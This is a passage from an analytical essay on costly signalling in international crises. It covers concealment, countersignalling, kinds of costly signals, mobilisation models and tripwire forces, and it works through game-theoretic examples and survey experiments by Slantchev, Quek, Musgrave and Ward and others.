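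Concealment also does not explain everything China failed to do. When the Americans were deciding whether to cross the 38th parallel, China had no large army hidden in Korea. Slantchev acknowledges that Mao hesitated for a long time before choosing a strategy, so some preparations may have been missing because Mao was undecided. The feint explains China's behavior better from mid-October onwards, when China was hiding an army in the field. Slantchev adds that war may already have been unavoidable by November.

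Historians also disagree about what China wanted. Slantchev cites Chen Jian for the view that the Chinese were eager to fight, which would explain their secrecy, since they would have had no interest in deterring anyone. He rejects both this view and Richard Ned Lebow's claim that the threat was credible and Washington mistakenly dismissed it. On any of these accounts, the lack of visible preparation did not reliably indicate whether China would fight.

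An observer who suspects concealment can ask whether the sender would fight much worse against a prepared enemy, and whether it could hide a large force. China could not counter American air power, but it could hide its troops through strict discipline and the cover of mountains and darkness. American officials knew that China was vulnerable to air attack. MacArthur told President Truman that if the Chinese tried to intervene "there would be the greatest slaughter". He saw this vulnerability as a reason for China to stay out, but it also gave China a reason to intervene secretly.

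Slantchev argues that open debate makes it harder for democratic leaders to hide their resolve. If so, restraint by a democracy is less likely to be a feint than the same restraint by a dictatorship.

### Saving strength for a later fight

A resolved state may also hold back because it will need its forces elsewhere. Daniel Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, modelled a state with limited means and several possible challengers, where fighting one uses up what the state needs against the next. If even resolved states would concede in this position, challengers learn nothing about a state's resolve from its concession. The usual objection to appeasement, that a concession shows weakness and so invites more demands, would not apply in that case.

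Suppose a state holds an outlying island and a home province, and a rival claims the island. A resolved state values the island at 3 and the province at 10, while an irresolute state values them at 0.5 and 4. Fighting would save the island but cause losses worth 1. If the state has plenty of troops, a resolved state gains 2 by fighting and an irresolute one would lose 0.5, so only an irresolute state gives up the island.

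Now suppose a second rival is about to attack the province, and fighting for the island would reduce the chance of holding the province from 90 to 60 per cent. A resolved government would lose 3 from that reduction and gain only 2 from saving the island. An irresolute government has even less reason to fight. Both give up the island, so an observer who started with even odds on the government's resolve should still have even odds.

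Fighting for the island might frighten off the second rival, which is why states are often reluctant to concede anything. But the battle would also leave fewer troops to defend the province, and even a rival impressed by the government's courage might attack because it could now win.

In 1901, while its army was fighting in South Africa, Britain gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America and let the United States build and run one alone. Over the next few years it concentrated more of its battleships in home waters, where Germany was the main concern. Britain went to war in 1914 over interests closer to home, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the canal treaty that it would not fight for them.

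The excuse no longer holds when the first prize is valuable enough. If a resolved government valued the island at 5, it would gain 4 by fighting and lose 3, so it would fight, and a concession would again reveal low resolve. Even a concession that reveals nothing about resolve may lead a rival to guess that the government is short of troops, which can make the government less secure without damaging its reputation for resolve.

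An observer can check this explanation by finding out whether the other commitment existed before the dispute began. If the government then sends the forces it held back to the province, that also supports the explanation. If it disbands them, or leaves the province as poorly defended as the island, saving strength was probably not the motive.

### Having nothing to prove

Some strong senders do less than middling ones because they expect observers to have other evidence of their strength. This is called *countersignalling*. In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) used three types of job applicant to show that it can be an equilibrium.

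In their example, high-productivity applicants are worth 900 to an employer, middling ones 700 and low-productivity ones 400. High and low types are equally common. Because school standards are lax, high and middling applicants both have good grades and can mention them at no cost. Low types have poor grades and would have to lie to claim good ones, at the risk of being caught. The employer will also hear from each applicant's former boss, who always praises high types, always criticises low ones and praises half of the middling ones.

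Suppose the employer believes that only middling applicants mention their grades, and pays those who do 700. An applicant who says nothing gets 900 if their former boss praises them, because the employer then concludes that they are a high type, and 400 if the boss criticizes them. A middling applicant would average 650 by keeping quiet, so they do better to mention their grades. A high type is sure of praise, so they keep quiet and get 900 instead of 700. Low types also keep quiet if lying would cost them at least 300, so only middling applicants mention their grades, as the employer believed.

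High types keep quiet about good grades partly to save themselves trouble, but also because mentioning the grades would lower the employer's opinion of them. It would suggest that they were worried about what the boss might say. Feltovich and colleagues show that in this example high types would keep quiet even if they received a bonus of up to 200 for mentioning their grades.

Countersignalling can work even if the other evidence is imperfect. If the boss is wrong about a quarter of high types and a quarter of low ones, a quiet applicant earns 775 after praise and 525 after criticism. High types can then expect 712.50 if they stay quiet, slightly more than the 700 they would get by mentioning their grades. But if the boss is wrong 30 per cent of the time, they can expect only 690 and should mention their grades. Countersignalling also requires middling types to keep signalling. If they stopped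 because it became too expensive, high types could no longer set themselves apart by staying quiet.

A government's record might be other evidence of its resolve. Suppose one government has twice gone to war for an ally and another has never been tested. If a rival threatens an ally of either, the untested government may have to send troops to be believed. The experienced one can be believed without sending any, and a hurried deployment might make people wonder whether something had changed.

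Countersignalling explains complete inaction better than half-measures. In the model, high types have to do exactly what low types do, not something between what low and middling types do, because otherwise middling types could copy them. If irresolute governments send no troops and moderately resolved ones send a division, a government that sends a battalion is not countersignalling in this sense. It could be countersignalling only if irresolute governments usually sent a battalion too.

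### What students did when they could countersignal

Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea in 1995, mostly with undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, sixteen participants drew slips that made four of them high types, eight middling and four low. Each then chose a good or a bad grade. Low types lost 350 points for choosing a good grade, middling types lost 25, and high types gained 25. Each participant also received a random test result, and a computer paid them the average productivity of everyone with the same grade and test result.

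In the ordinary signalling sessions, every type had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, so the result gave no information about a player's type. In the countersignalling sessions, high types always passed, low types always failed and middling types passed half the time. Theory predicted that high types would always choose good grades in the signalling sessions and never in the countersignalling sessions. Each kind had four sessions, nearly all twelve rounds long.

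| Share choosing a good grade | High types | Middling types | Low types |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signalling sessions:** first three rounds | 98% | 77% | 25% |
| Last three rounds (10–12) | 95% | 95% | 23% |
| **Countersignalling sessions:** first three rounds | 98% | 80% | 13% |
| Last three rounds (10–12) | 56% | 75% | 4% |

At first, high types behaved identically in both kinds of session. By the final round, only 7 of 16 in the countersignalling sessions chose a good grade, compared with 11 of 12 in the signalling sessions. Participants could evidently learn to turn down a bonus to look better.

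However, they learned slowly and far from completely. If the other high types were still choosing good grades, a high type gained by choosing a bad one only when at least seven of the eight middling types chose good ones, which happened in 18 of 48 rounds. Sessions also varied widely, with high types choosing good grades 58 per cent of the time overall in one session and 96 per cent in another. In the late rounds, high types chose good grades less often than middling types, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

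The larger gap in the evidence is that the experiment tested whether senders can countersignal, but not whether people recognise it. A computer set the wages by calculating who had actually chosen what. A strong performer who keeps quiet relies on the observer to work out why, and a human employer might have marked down everyone with a bad grade.

An observer can check for countersignalling by looking for other evidence that would make the signal unnecessary. That evidence must be much more favourable to resolved senders than to irresolute ones. The observer should also be able to find less established senders who do take the costly step, because if nobody takes it, holding back does not set a sender apart.

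### When the larger step defeats its purpose

A fuller commitment may also undermine the sender's goal. A division placed near a border to protect an ally could look like preparation for an invasion and lead the other side to attack first. A battalion may protect the ally better because it is too small to invade.

A large step can also make it harder for an opponent to give way. When a government threatens another in public, whichever side backs down is humiliated in front of its own people. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), as Slantchev summarises it, describes an equilibrium in which the target is just as likely to resist a public threat as a private one, even though a private threat puts less at stake and so appears to be the weaker signal. Giving way in private is less humiliating, so the target may do so even while suspecting a bluff. In this equilibrium, a resolved government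 gains nothing by going public and is willing to threaten either way, while an irresolute one always threatens in private.

A private threat in this equilibrium is still some evidence of weakness. If resolved governments threatened privately half the time, an observer who began with even odds would put the chance that a government is resolved at 33 per cent after seeing it make a private threat. But the private threat works as often as a public one would, so a government that cares more about the outcome than about its image may accept looking somewhat weak.

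A resolved actor may hold back when a larger sacrifice would benefit a third party whose gain harms the actor's cause. Suppose a manufacturer wants to reduce pollution and could close all its plants or only the dirtiest. If it closed them all, its customers would move to a competitor that pollutes more, and total pollution would rise. Closing only some may be the most it can do for its cause, however much it is willing to lose. But if the competitor is already working at full capacity, most of the customers cannot move, and this reason no longer justifies keeping the other plants open.

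The best way to judge whether a sender that holds back is resolved is to look at what else it does. If one sacrifice would backfire, a resolved sender should be willing to make a different one of similar size. A government that fears provoking an invasion can pay for its ally's air defences or build shelters. The manufacturer can clean up its remaining plants, spending as much as closing them would have cost. A sender that gives a good reason for avoiding one sacrifice but then avoids every other is behaving as an irresolute sender would.

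### When to believe the excuse

But irresolute actors can make the same excuses. Any government that sends too few troops can say that it did not want to provoke anyone, or that it needed the rest elsewhere. Like any assurance that requires no sacrifice, the excuse should not persuade anyone by itself.

The earlier battalion example helps show how much an excuse can help a government that holds back. When 20 per cent of resolved governments and 40 per cent of irresolute ones sent a battalion, seeing one reduced the enemy's estimate of resolve from 50 to 33 per cent. Now suppose that a division really would provoke an attack in a quarter of crises, regardless of the government's resolve. In those crises, 60 per cent of resolved governments send a battalion, while irresolute ones behave as before. Every government that sends a battalion says it wanted to avoid provocation.

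| What the enemy can find out about the danger of provocation | Its belief, after seeing a battalion, that the government is resolved |
|---|---|
| The danger is real | 60% |
| There is no such danger | 33% |
| It cannot tell | 43% |

If the enemy can confirm the danger, the battalion becomes a sign of resolve. If it can't, its estimate of the chance that the government is resolved rises from 33 to 43 per cent, but only because it knows that such dangers sometimes exist. The enemy would have reached the same figure if the government had said nothing.

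An excuse for holding back is credible when the observer can verify it from evidence that the sender does not control. For example, a second front that existed before the crisis is better evidence than one the government first reports when its ally asks for help. The verified circumstance must also increase holding back more among resolved senders than among irresolute ones. If it increased holding back equally in both groups, confirming it would not improve the sender's reputation.

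A sender can make its excuse more credible by saying in advance when the excuse will expire. A government might announce that it will send the division once the war on its other front ends. If that war ends and the division stays at home, the observer learns much more than it did when the government sent only a battalion. An irresolute government has reason to avoid naming a condition that could soon be met, especially if its voters would punish it for breaking its word.

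Observers should grow more suspicious when a government repeatedly makes excuses for holding back. If a genuine obstacle comes up in a quarter of crises, and the crises are unrelated, it should come up in three in a row only about once in 64 times, whereas an irresolute government can claim one every time. But crises are often related, and a poor country may have the same genuine shortage of troops for decades, so observers should count separate obstacles rather than occasions.

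Concealment is different because a sender cannot give it as a reason at the time without defeating its purpose. A state that announces that it is hiding its strength warns its enemy to prepare. Countersignalling has a milder version of the same problem, since an applicant who explains that he is too good to mention his grades has in effect mentioned them. In both cases, the observer has to think of the explanation without the sender's help. If a government backs down and only later claims that it was hiding its strength, the claim is not evidence that it was.

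An observer who cannot rule out concealment can still take precautions against it, and needs much less certainty to do so than to judge whether the sender is resolved. In the numerical version of Slantchev's model, the opponent should arm once it puts the chance that the country is strong above 25 per cent, even though weakness is still the more likely explanation for the modest demand.

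## How the kind of cost changes what a small step says

In the example of the defended province, every sacrifice was money that could not be recovered. Governments can also put their reputation at risk, commit to years of spending, or buy something that is useful only if they fight. An observer can therefore draw quite different conclusions from two steps of the same size.

### Four ways to pay

Quek sorts costs by when the sender incurs them and by whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word. Fearon's sunk costs and tied-hands costs differ in both respects, so Fearon's scheme omits the other two combinations.

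| | The same whatever the sender does later | Depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | *Sunk cost:* a military exercise held far from the disputed border | *Reducible cost:* bomb shelters, which repay the expense if the government goes to war as it threatened |
| **Paid later** | *Instalment cost:* the upkeep of a base abroad | *Tied-hands cost:* voters' anger if a president abandons an ally he vowed to defend |

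Building a nuclear base in an allied country is a sunk cost, and running it is an instalment cost. Quek cites a Pentagon figure of $384 million for building special storage at existing airbases. He estimates that a base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain, assuming the cost of the whole American arsenal is spread evenly over its warheads. At that rate, total spending on upkeep soon matches the cost of construction.

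With instalments, unlike sunk costs, the sender may stop paying. Sometimes it can't, for instance when dismantling a base would cost more than keeping it open. If it can, its promise to keep paying needs other backing, such as a penalty for missing a payment.

Keeping one's word can offset a reducible cost in three ways. The simplest is prepayment. A government that has already bought its ammunition has less left to buy if war comes, so its threat to fight is easier to believe. The second is to reduce the harm a war would do, for example by evacuating people who live near the border. The third is to regain political support. A leader who raises taxes for defence will be unpopular, but may recover if a war proves the decision right.

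These distinctions may help explain why governments often signal resolve with cheap gestures that barely improve their military position, a puzzle that the political scientist Robert Jervis raised in 1970. Jervis counted Kennedy's measures in the Berlin crisis of 1961 among these gestures. Kennedy started a civil defence programme and planned fallout shelters, neither of which would have helped to hold Berlin. But shelters would have made a war less terrible for Americans, and Quek argues that this made the threat to fight more believable.

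In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy similarly warned of "many months of sacrifice", an instalment cost, when he announced a naval blockade of the island. He also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo, a reducible cost. Just before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement on 26 October, he received a Soviet military intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. The same batch of intelligence included reports of an American military alert and a leak that intervention in Cuba was close, so it is impossible to say how much the hospital report mattered.

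### The same step under each kind of cost

In the earlier example, defenders' values ranged from 0 to 10. War was an even gamble that cost 2, so the 60 per cent of defenders with values above 4 would fight. Suppose each defender can now take a step of size 1, and assume for the moment that the step always deters the challenger.

If the cost is sunk, a defender who would otherwise yield loses 1 by taking the step but keeps the province, so it takes the step if it values the province at more than 1. Defenders who would fight also take the step, since it spares them a war. They are still the ones with values above 4, who make up 6 of the 9 points between 1 and 10, or 67 per cent.

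With a tied-hands cost, the defender makes a vow and loses 1 only if it later yields. It loses nothing if the vow deters the challenger, so every defender makes one. If a challenge came anyway, yielding would now leave the defender with −1 instead of 0. It would therefore fight if half its value, minus 2, exceeded −1, which happens when its value is above 2. Those values cover 8 points of the 10-point range, or 80 per cent.

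A reducible cost has both effects. The defender pays 1 immediately and gets it all back if it fights. The payment deters defenders with values below 1, and the refund makes those with values above 2 willing to fight. The result is 8 points out of 9, or 89 per cent.

For an instalment cost, suppose defenders of every type default half the time. The step then costs 0.5 on average, so defenders with values above 0.5 take it. Of these, the ones with values above 4 would fight. They cover 6 points of a 9.5-point range, or about 63 per cent of the defenders who take the step.

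| Kind of cost | Defenders who take the step | Defenders who would fight after taking it | Share of senders who would fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Values above 1 | Values above 4 | 67% |
| Tied hands | All | Values above 2 | 80% |
| Reducible | Values above 1 | Values above 2 | 89% |
| Instalment, with default half the time | Values above 0.5 | Values above 4 | 63% |

The sunk cost and the instalments work only because whether a defender takes the step depends on how much they value the province. Whether they make the vow doesn't depend on this, so a challenger who hears it learns nothing about how much the defender values the province. But the vow makes the defender more likely to fight, and the challenger has to take that into account.

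The vow is risky for the defender. If the challenger attacks by mistake, a defender with a value of 3 will fight to avoid the penalty and end up with −0.5. Without the vow, it would have yielded and ended up with 0. This helps explain why Fearon concluded that tying hands carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs does.

### How small a step can be and still work

So far we have assumed that the step deters the challenger. The challenger in the earlier example holds off only if it thinks a fight is at least 70 per cent likely. A vow of 1 and a reducible cost of 1 both meet that threshold, but a sunk cost of 1 falls just short, at 67 per cent. A sunk cost of 1 could deter the challenger at most 70 per cent of the time, because if it worked more often, too many defenders who would yield would find the step worthwhile.

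The same arithmetic gives the smallest step of each kind that would reliably deter this challenger and the smallest that would leave no bluffers.

| Kind of cost | Smallest step that makes a fight 70% likely | Smallest step after which every sender would fight |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 1.43 | 4 |
| Tied hands | 0.50 | 2 |
| Reducible | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Instalment, with default half the time | 2.86 | 8 |

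An observer who knew only that a government had made "a sacrifice of 1" could not tell whether that was plenty or too little. It would be nearly three times what was needed if the cost were reducible, but only about a third of what was needed if it were an instalment cost.

How suspicious a small step looks also depends on the kind of cost. A defender who values the province at 9 might make a small sunk sacrifice rather than a large one just to save money. The same defender has no such reason to make a small vow, because it would fight if challenged and then owe nothing, however large the penalty for yielding. In the model, only a defender who might back down has a reason to keep the penalty low, so choosing a weak vow when a strong one was available is a worse sign than making a small payment. A real government might still choose a weak vow because it can't foresee every crisis in which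 the vow would apply, which is Reiter's explanation for why governments prefer flexible commitments.

With a reducible cost, the sender loses most when the signal succeeds. Quek notes in the supplement that if the defender can recover the whole cost by fighting, it bears that cost only if there is no war. A government confident that its shelters will prevent a war may therefore reasonably build only a few.

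### Why mobilisation is hard to classify

Calling up an army costs money at once, but it also makes victory more likely, which gives the government more reason to fight. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that almost all earlier models left out this second effect because they treated the chance of victory as fixed. Fearon, for example, thought the financial costs of mobilising were too small to deter bluffers, and looked to domestic politics for a stronger signal.

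Suppose the defender's step of 1 pays for a mobilisation that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. Defenders with values above 1 still take the step, but the value above which they would fight falls from 4 to 3.3. That makes a fight 74 per cent likely, enough to deter the challenger that a pure sunk cost of 1 could not reliably deter. The challenger would also do worse in a war than before, so a lower chance of a fight would be enough to deter it.

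Mobilisation can also involve the other kinds of cost. Keeping soldiers under arms is an instalment cost, and buying supplies early is a prepaid one. Models differ on whether prepayment works as a signal. Slantchev reports that a 2003 study by Rector, which treated mobilisation only as early payment of part of the cost of war, found that it had no value as a signal. Quek counts prepayment as a signal because it makes the threat cheaper to carry out.

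In Slantchev's own model, two states mobilise in turn. The first holds a territory and does not know how much its rival wants it. The holder chooses the size of its army, and the rival then either gives up its claim or mobilises its own. Next, the holder gives way or resists, and if it resists, the rival backs down or attacks. Each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the forces.

In one of Slantchev's numerical examples, the holder values the territory at 0.6, and the rival's value could be anything from 0 to 1. War costs the holder 0.2 and the rival only 0.01. The holder's best choice is to mobilise 0.25. The table shows what the rival then does, with the sizes of the smaller armies calculated from Slantchev's formula.

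| Rival's value for the territory | Rival mobilises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Nothing | The holder keeps the territory |
| 0.36 to 0.55 | Between 0.05 and 0.12 | The holder resists and the rival attacks |
| Above 0.55 | 0.50 | The holder gives way |

Rivals in the middle row mobilise at most a quarter of what would make the holder give way. Their small armies accurately show that they value the territory less than the rivals in the bottom row do. But they all attack, so a holder who treated a small army as a bluff would always be wrong. A rival that values the territory at 0.5 would gain nothing by spending 0.50 to win it peacefully. It does slightly better with a small army, even though that army wins only 29 per cent of the time.

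The bluffers in Slantchev's examples take the larger step. If war costs the rival 0.35 instead of 0.01, the holder expects less trouble and mobilises only 0.07. The rival can then make the holder give way by mobilising 0.33. Every rival with a value above 0.33 does so, including the 13 per cent of them who are bluffing and would back down if the holder resisted. None tries a smaller army, because the holder would resist it.

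The holder can also be trapped by its own partial commitment. If it knew that the rival's value was 0.5, it would mobilise 0.37 and the rival would give up. Because it does not know, it mobilises 0.25, which is enough to make fighting better than surrendering for the holder but too little to deter this rival. By the time the war starts, each side knows what the other will do, and neither has a reason to stop.

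These results depend on the dispute being all-or-nothing. In the model, neither state can offer to divide the territory, though a division might be better for the rivals in the middle row than a war they will probably lose. But the basic point about mobilisation is more general. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation from Purdue University, takes it further, arguing that a state may do better to mobilise than to tie its hands, since an army will still be useful if deterrence fails. A government can therefore have reasons for choosing the size of its army that have little to do with signalling resolve.

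### Twelve versions of one threat

Quek tested how people respond to each kind of cost in four experiments on 5 and 6 December 2017. The participants were 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They all read that Countries X and Z disputed a territory and that X had threatened war unless Z withdrew.

They then read what the threat cost X, on a scale from 0 ("costless") to 10 ("extremely costly"). Each participant saw only one kind of cost and one amount (0, 2 or 10). In the reducible version, for example, X had paid the amount and would get all of it back if it carried out the threat. Participants judged how likely X was to carry out the threat, and Quek converted their answers to a score from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

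| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | −0.43 (not significant) |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | −0.27 (not significant) |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +0.93 (significant) |

Threats with a cost of 10 scored significantly higher than free ones for every kind of cost except instalments, where the gain of 0.35 could easily have been due to chance. Quek takes this weaker result as a sign that people discount future costs.

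A threat with a small cost of 2, however, was no more believable than a free one, except when X could win the money back. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's conjecture about half-hearted signals.

The data support only the weaker claim that a small cost was no better than nothing, not that it was worse. The largest drop, for sunk costs, had a p-value of 0.11, meaning that if the small cost had no effect, a difference at least that big would appear about one time in nine. The reported figures are compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of nearly a full point to a rise of about a tenth of a point.

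All three scores fell, which is suggestive. Pooling the three comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.06, but that overstates the evidence, because the only reason to leave out the fourth score is that it rose.

### Is a cost of 2 a bad sign or just a small one?

Participants could have given the small cost no credit for two reasons. They may have reasoned as Fearon suggested, noticing that costlier signals existed and wondering why X had not sent one. Or they may have thought that 2 out of 10 was too little to matter, without drawing any conclusion from the fact that X had not sent a costlier signal.

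The experiments cannot separate these explanations. Every participant saw the full scale, but according to the wording in Quek's supplement, they were not told that X could pay 10. A direct test would tell some participants that 2 was the most X could pay and others that X could have paid 10. If Fearon is right, the second group should find the threat less believable. If 2 just sounds trivial, both groups should find it equally believable.

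An earlier set of experiments favours the second explanation. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, randomly assigned high resolve to some senders and let them choose whether to pay for a threat. Participants played for money, either online or in a laboratory. Senders could pay 2 for the threat or choose a free alternative, so nobody was passing up a larger payment. The payoffs also made this small cost sufficient in theory, because paying it proved the sender's resolve in the game's only separating equilibrium.

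The senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, with resolved ones paying more often. But receivers were just as likely to yield to a free threat as to one the sender had paid for, so a sender who paid to be more persuasive would have wasted the payment. Free threats deterred 51 per cent of receivers online and 56 per cent in the laboratory, although a receiver who followed the theory would have resisted them.

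So people may ignore a small cost even when they have no larger one to compare it with. This is a problem for senders, but it differs from the inference Fearon described.

The exception for reducible costs should be treated with caution too. Scores for free threats ranged from 3.11 in the reducible version to 4.45 in the tied-hands version, though they should have been the same in all four experiments because X bore no cost whatever it did. Quek assigned participants at random, so the wording is the most likely cause. The gap of 1.34 is larger than any effect of cost in the first three experiments.

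A small reducible cost raised the score from 3.11 to 4.04, still below the score for a free threat in the tied-hands wording. The comparison within the reducible version is sound because the wording differed only in the amount. But part of the rise may reflect how unconvincing that version sounded when X had nothing to win back. These scores are not enough to conclude that governments should prefer shelters to vows.

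The results also only partly match the province example. A small reducible cost was the most convincing in that example, and it was the only small cost that helped in the experiments. But a small vow should have come second, and it did not persuade participants. They may have assumed that a penalty of 2 would not change X's mind about a war. Quek suggests that the prospect of recovering a loss is especially vivid, and that it could also make the sender more determined, because people take greater risks to recover losses than to make equal gains. The experiments do not test this idea because nobody in them had a loss to recover.

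### When a free message already says something

Small costs may add so little partly because people already give words some credit. In Quek's sunk-cost experiment, 54 per cent of those who read about a free threat thought X would carry it out, so a small cost has to raise belief from that level rather than from zero.

In *Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros compared free and costly messages in a game where some players wanted to cooperate and others did not. If everyone had been purely self-interested, the uncooperative players would have copied the cooperative players' messages. When messages were free, about half of the uncooperative players did not copy them, which made the messages informative. The paper attributes their restraint to a reluctance to make promises they would break.

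Charging for messages made cooperative players more likely to act on each one, but it also led players to send fewer. The second effect was larger, so cooperative players were better off when messages were free. A small cost can thus make a signal more credible while leaving the people it was supposed to help worse off.

In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) varied the effort required to send a promise in smaller steps. One player could split 16 tokens evenly with a partner or hand the partner control, which raised the total to 24. The partner could then share the tokens equally or keep them all. Beforehand, the partner could send a promise to share after positioning 0, 1, 3, 8 or 20 sliders on a screen, depending on the group. Positioning 20 sliders took about a minute.

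The 204 participants trusted their partners more when the partners' promises had taken more work. Among promises that took some work, each extra slider raised the rate of trust by about 0.6 percentage points, or roughly 12 points between 1 slider and 20. With the free promise included, the trend was weaker and just missed statistical significance. Partners who had worked harder were no more likely to keep their promises. Participants seemed to know this, because they rated their partners' honesty about the same at every level of effort. Bradley suggests they may have been rewarding the effort out of consideration for the partner.

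These small promises were not partial commitments, since nobody who moved one slider could have chosen to move 20. The finding is also fragile, because in a second experiment with 103 participants, harder promises earned no more trust than easier ones, and making a promise earned no more trust than staying silent. Bradley suspects that participants were confused by a new rule under which chance sometimes made the partner's decision.

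### Who is judging the cost

Participants in an online survey may judge signals differently from foreign ministers. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the members thought a country was, and the public responded to both as well. This makes it less likely that Quek's results for large costs are limited to amateurs. However, the study compared costly signals with no such signal, so it does not show how politicians would judge a small cost next to a larger alternative.

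The politicians also disagreed about how credible the signals were. Their general views on foreign policy explained the differences better than their military or political experience did. A government that sends a small signal to a foreign cabinet may therefore find some members much easier to convince than others.

Surveys that state the cost as a number also remove a difficulty that real observers face. Respondents were told that Country X's cost was 2, but the Soviet leadership had to judge for itself how costly a battle group in Berlin was. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, found that people's existing beliefs influence how costly they think a signal is, because they accept information that fits their views and dismiss information that doesn't. Someone who already thinks a rival is insincere can decide that its sacrifice was small, and then treat that as proof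 of insincerity.

Quek left the countries' names, histories and relative strength out of the scenarios so that only the cost could explain participants' answers. But those details supply most of the possible reasons why a sender stopped short. Participants who aren't told what resources X had, or what else it needed its army for, have little basis for excusing a small step or holding it against X.

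In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) tested more concrete steps of different sizes in a survey experiment with a representative sample of Americans. Respondents believed hostile signals more readily than friendly ones. They found a country credible as an aggressor when it mobilised a small proportion of its army, but a country that withdrew even a large proportion did not persuade them that it wanted better relations.

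A small step was enough in Kim's mobilisation study but not in Quek's study. The results are compatible because the participants were answering different questions. Kim's participants judged whether a country was hostile, and mobilising even a few troops is evidence of that. Quek's participants already knew that X had threatened war and had to judge whether it would follow through. A small step can show that a country is hostile without settling whether it will carry out a threat.

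The withdrawal result concerns *reassurance*, signalling that one will not harm or exploit the other side. Even a large withdrawal failed to reassure, so the size of the step cannot have been the only obstacle. A country that pulls back most of its troops can send them forward again, and a suspicious observer may give more weight to this than to the number withdrawn.

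## Small forces as tripwires

A government can reverse most troop movements by ordering the soldiers home. Withdrawing is harder once an enemy has killed some of them, because it would leave the killings unanswered. Tripwire forces, which are too small to stop an attack themselves, depend on this difficulty.

If tripwires work, a small commitment can bind a government as firmly as a large one. In the province example, a weak vow suggested weak resolve when the defender could have made a strong one. But the penalty for abandoning soldiers under attack may depend little on how many there are. If voters would be as angry about losing one battalion as about losing ten, a government that sends one has saved money, and its choice isn't evidence of weak resolve.

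### Schelling on the Berlin garrison

Schelling's example was West Berlin, where about 7,000 American soldiers served in an allied garrison of 12,000, surrounded by Soviet forces. He asked what so few men could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die."

1. The Soviet army could overrun the city, but only by killing American soldiers.
2. Those soldiers represented the pride, honour and reputation of the United States, so Washington would have no graceful way to give up.
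3. It would therefore respond with a larger force, and the fighting could grow into a nuclear war.
4. Soviet leaders could foresee this, so they would leave West Berlin alone.

Schelling added that the city was too small for Washington to ignore even a minor encroachment, and that its tiny garrison was apparently holding off the entire Red Army.

The argument fails if Washington could accept the deaths and stay out. It also fails if the attacker could win before help arrived and then hold what it had taken. To see how the two problems differ, suppose a territory is worth 10 to an attacker, which would lose 5 in a war with the territory's protector. The attacker keeps the territory if the protector stays out, and may still keep it if the protector intervenes.

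| Chance that the protector intervenes | Attacker's average gain if it has a 10% chance of holding on | Attacker's average gain if it has a 60% chance of holding on |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 65% | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 80% | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| 100% | −4.0 | 1.0 |

If the attacker would probably lose the captured territory once the protector intervened, it holds off when the chance of intervention is above about 71 per cent. A tripwire that raises that chance from 50 to 65 per cent makes the protector more credible but does not prevent the attack. If the attacker can dig in and expect to keep its gains, it attacks even when it is certain the protector will fight.

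### Do deaths force a government to fight?

Reiter and other critics of tripwires point to times when American deaths did not lead to a larger war. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers in the Atlantic and killed 126 men. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, the public was not outraged, and recruitment to the navy fell by 15 per cent. The United States also lost peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, and both times it eventually withdrew the rest without a public backlash.

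These cases show that the deaths of soldiers don't automatically lead to escalation. They aren't close matches for Berlin, though, because the United States had not staked its reputation on defending Lebanon or Somalia, and few Americans thought their own security depended on either.

Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tried to measure how much a tripwire affects public opinion. In their first experiment, which they describe in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (Good Authority, 2018), 1,200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk each read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The researchers randomly varied fifteen characteristics of the scenarios so they could estimate the effect of each one separately.

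| What participants read | Compared with | Approximate change in support for American intervention |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim's country | No troops | +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No troops | +3 points |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 points |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | No approval | +5 points |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 points |
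| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 points |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 points |

A few thousand soldiers raised support as much as tens of thousands did, which fits the idea that a tripwire need not be large. But the effect was small in both cases. The prospect of several thousand casualties reduced support more than twice as much as the presence of troops raised it.

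In these scenarios, however, nobody had attacked the American troops, so the experiment did not test the reaction to their deaths. Musgrave and Ward ran two experiments on attacks against troops stationed abroad, reported in the working paper *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation. Musgrave and Ward's later article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), concludes that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

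The distinction between revenge and reputation matters to the ally because a government can satisfy a demand for revenge by bombing the attacker's bases and still leave the ally under occupation. To protect a reputation for defending allies, the government would also have to help the ally.

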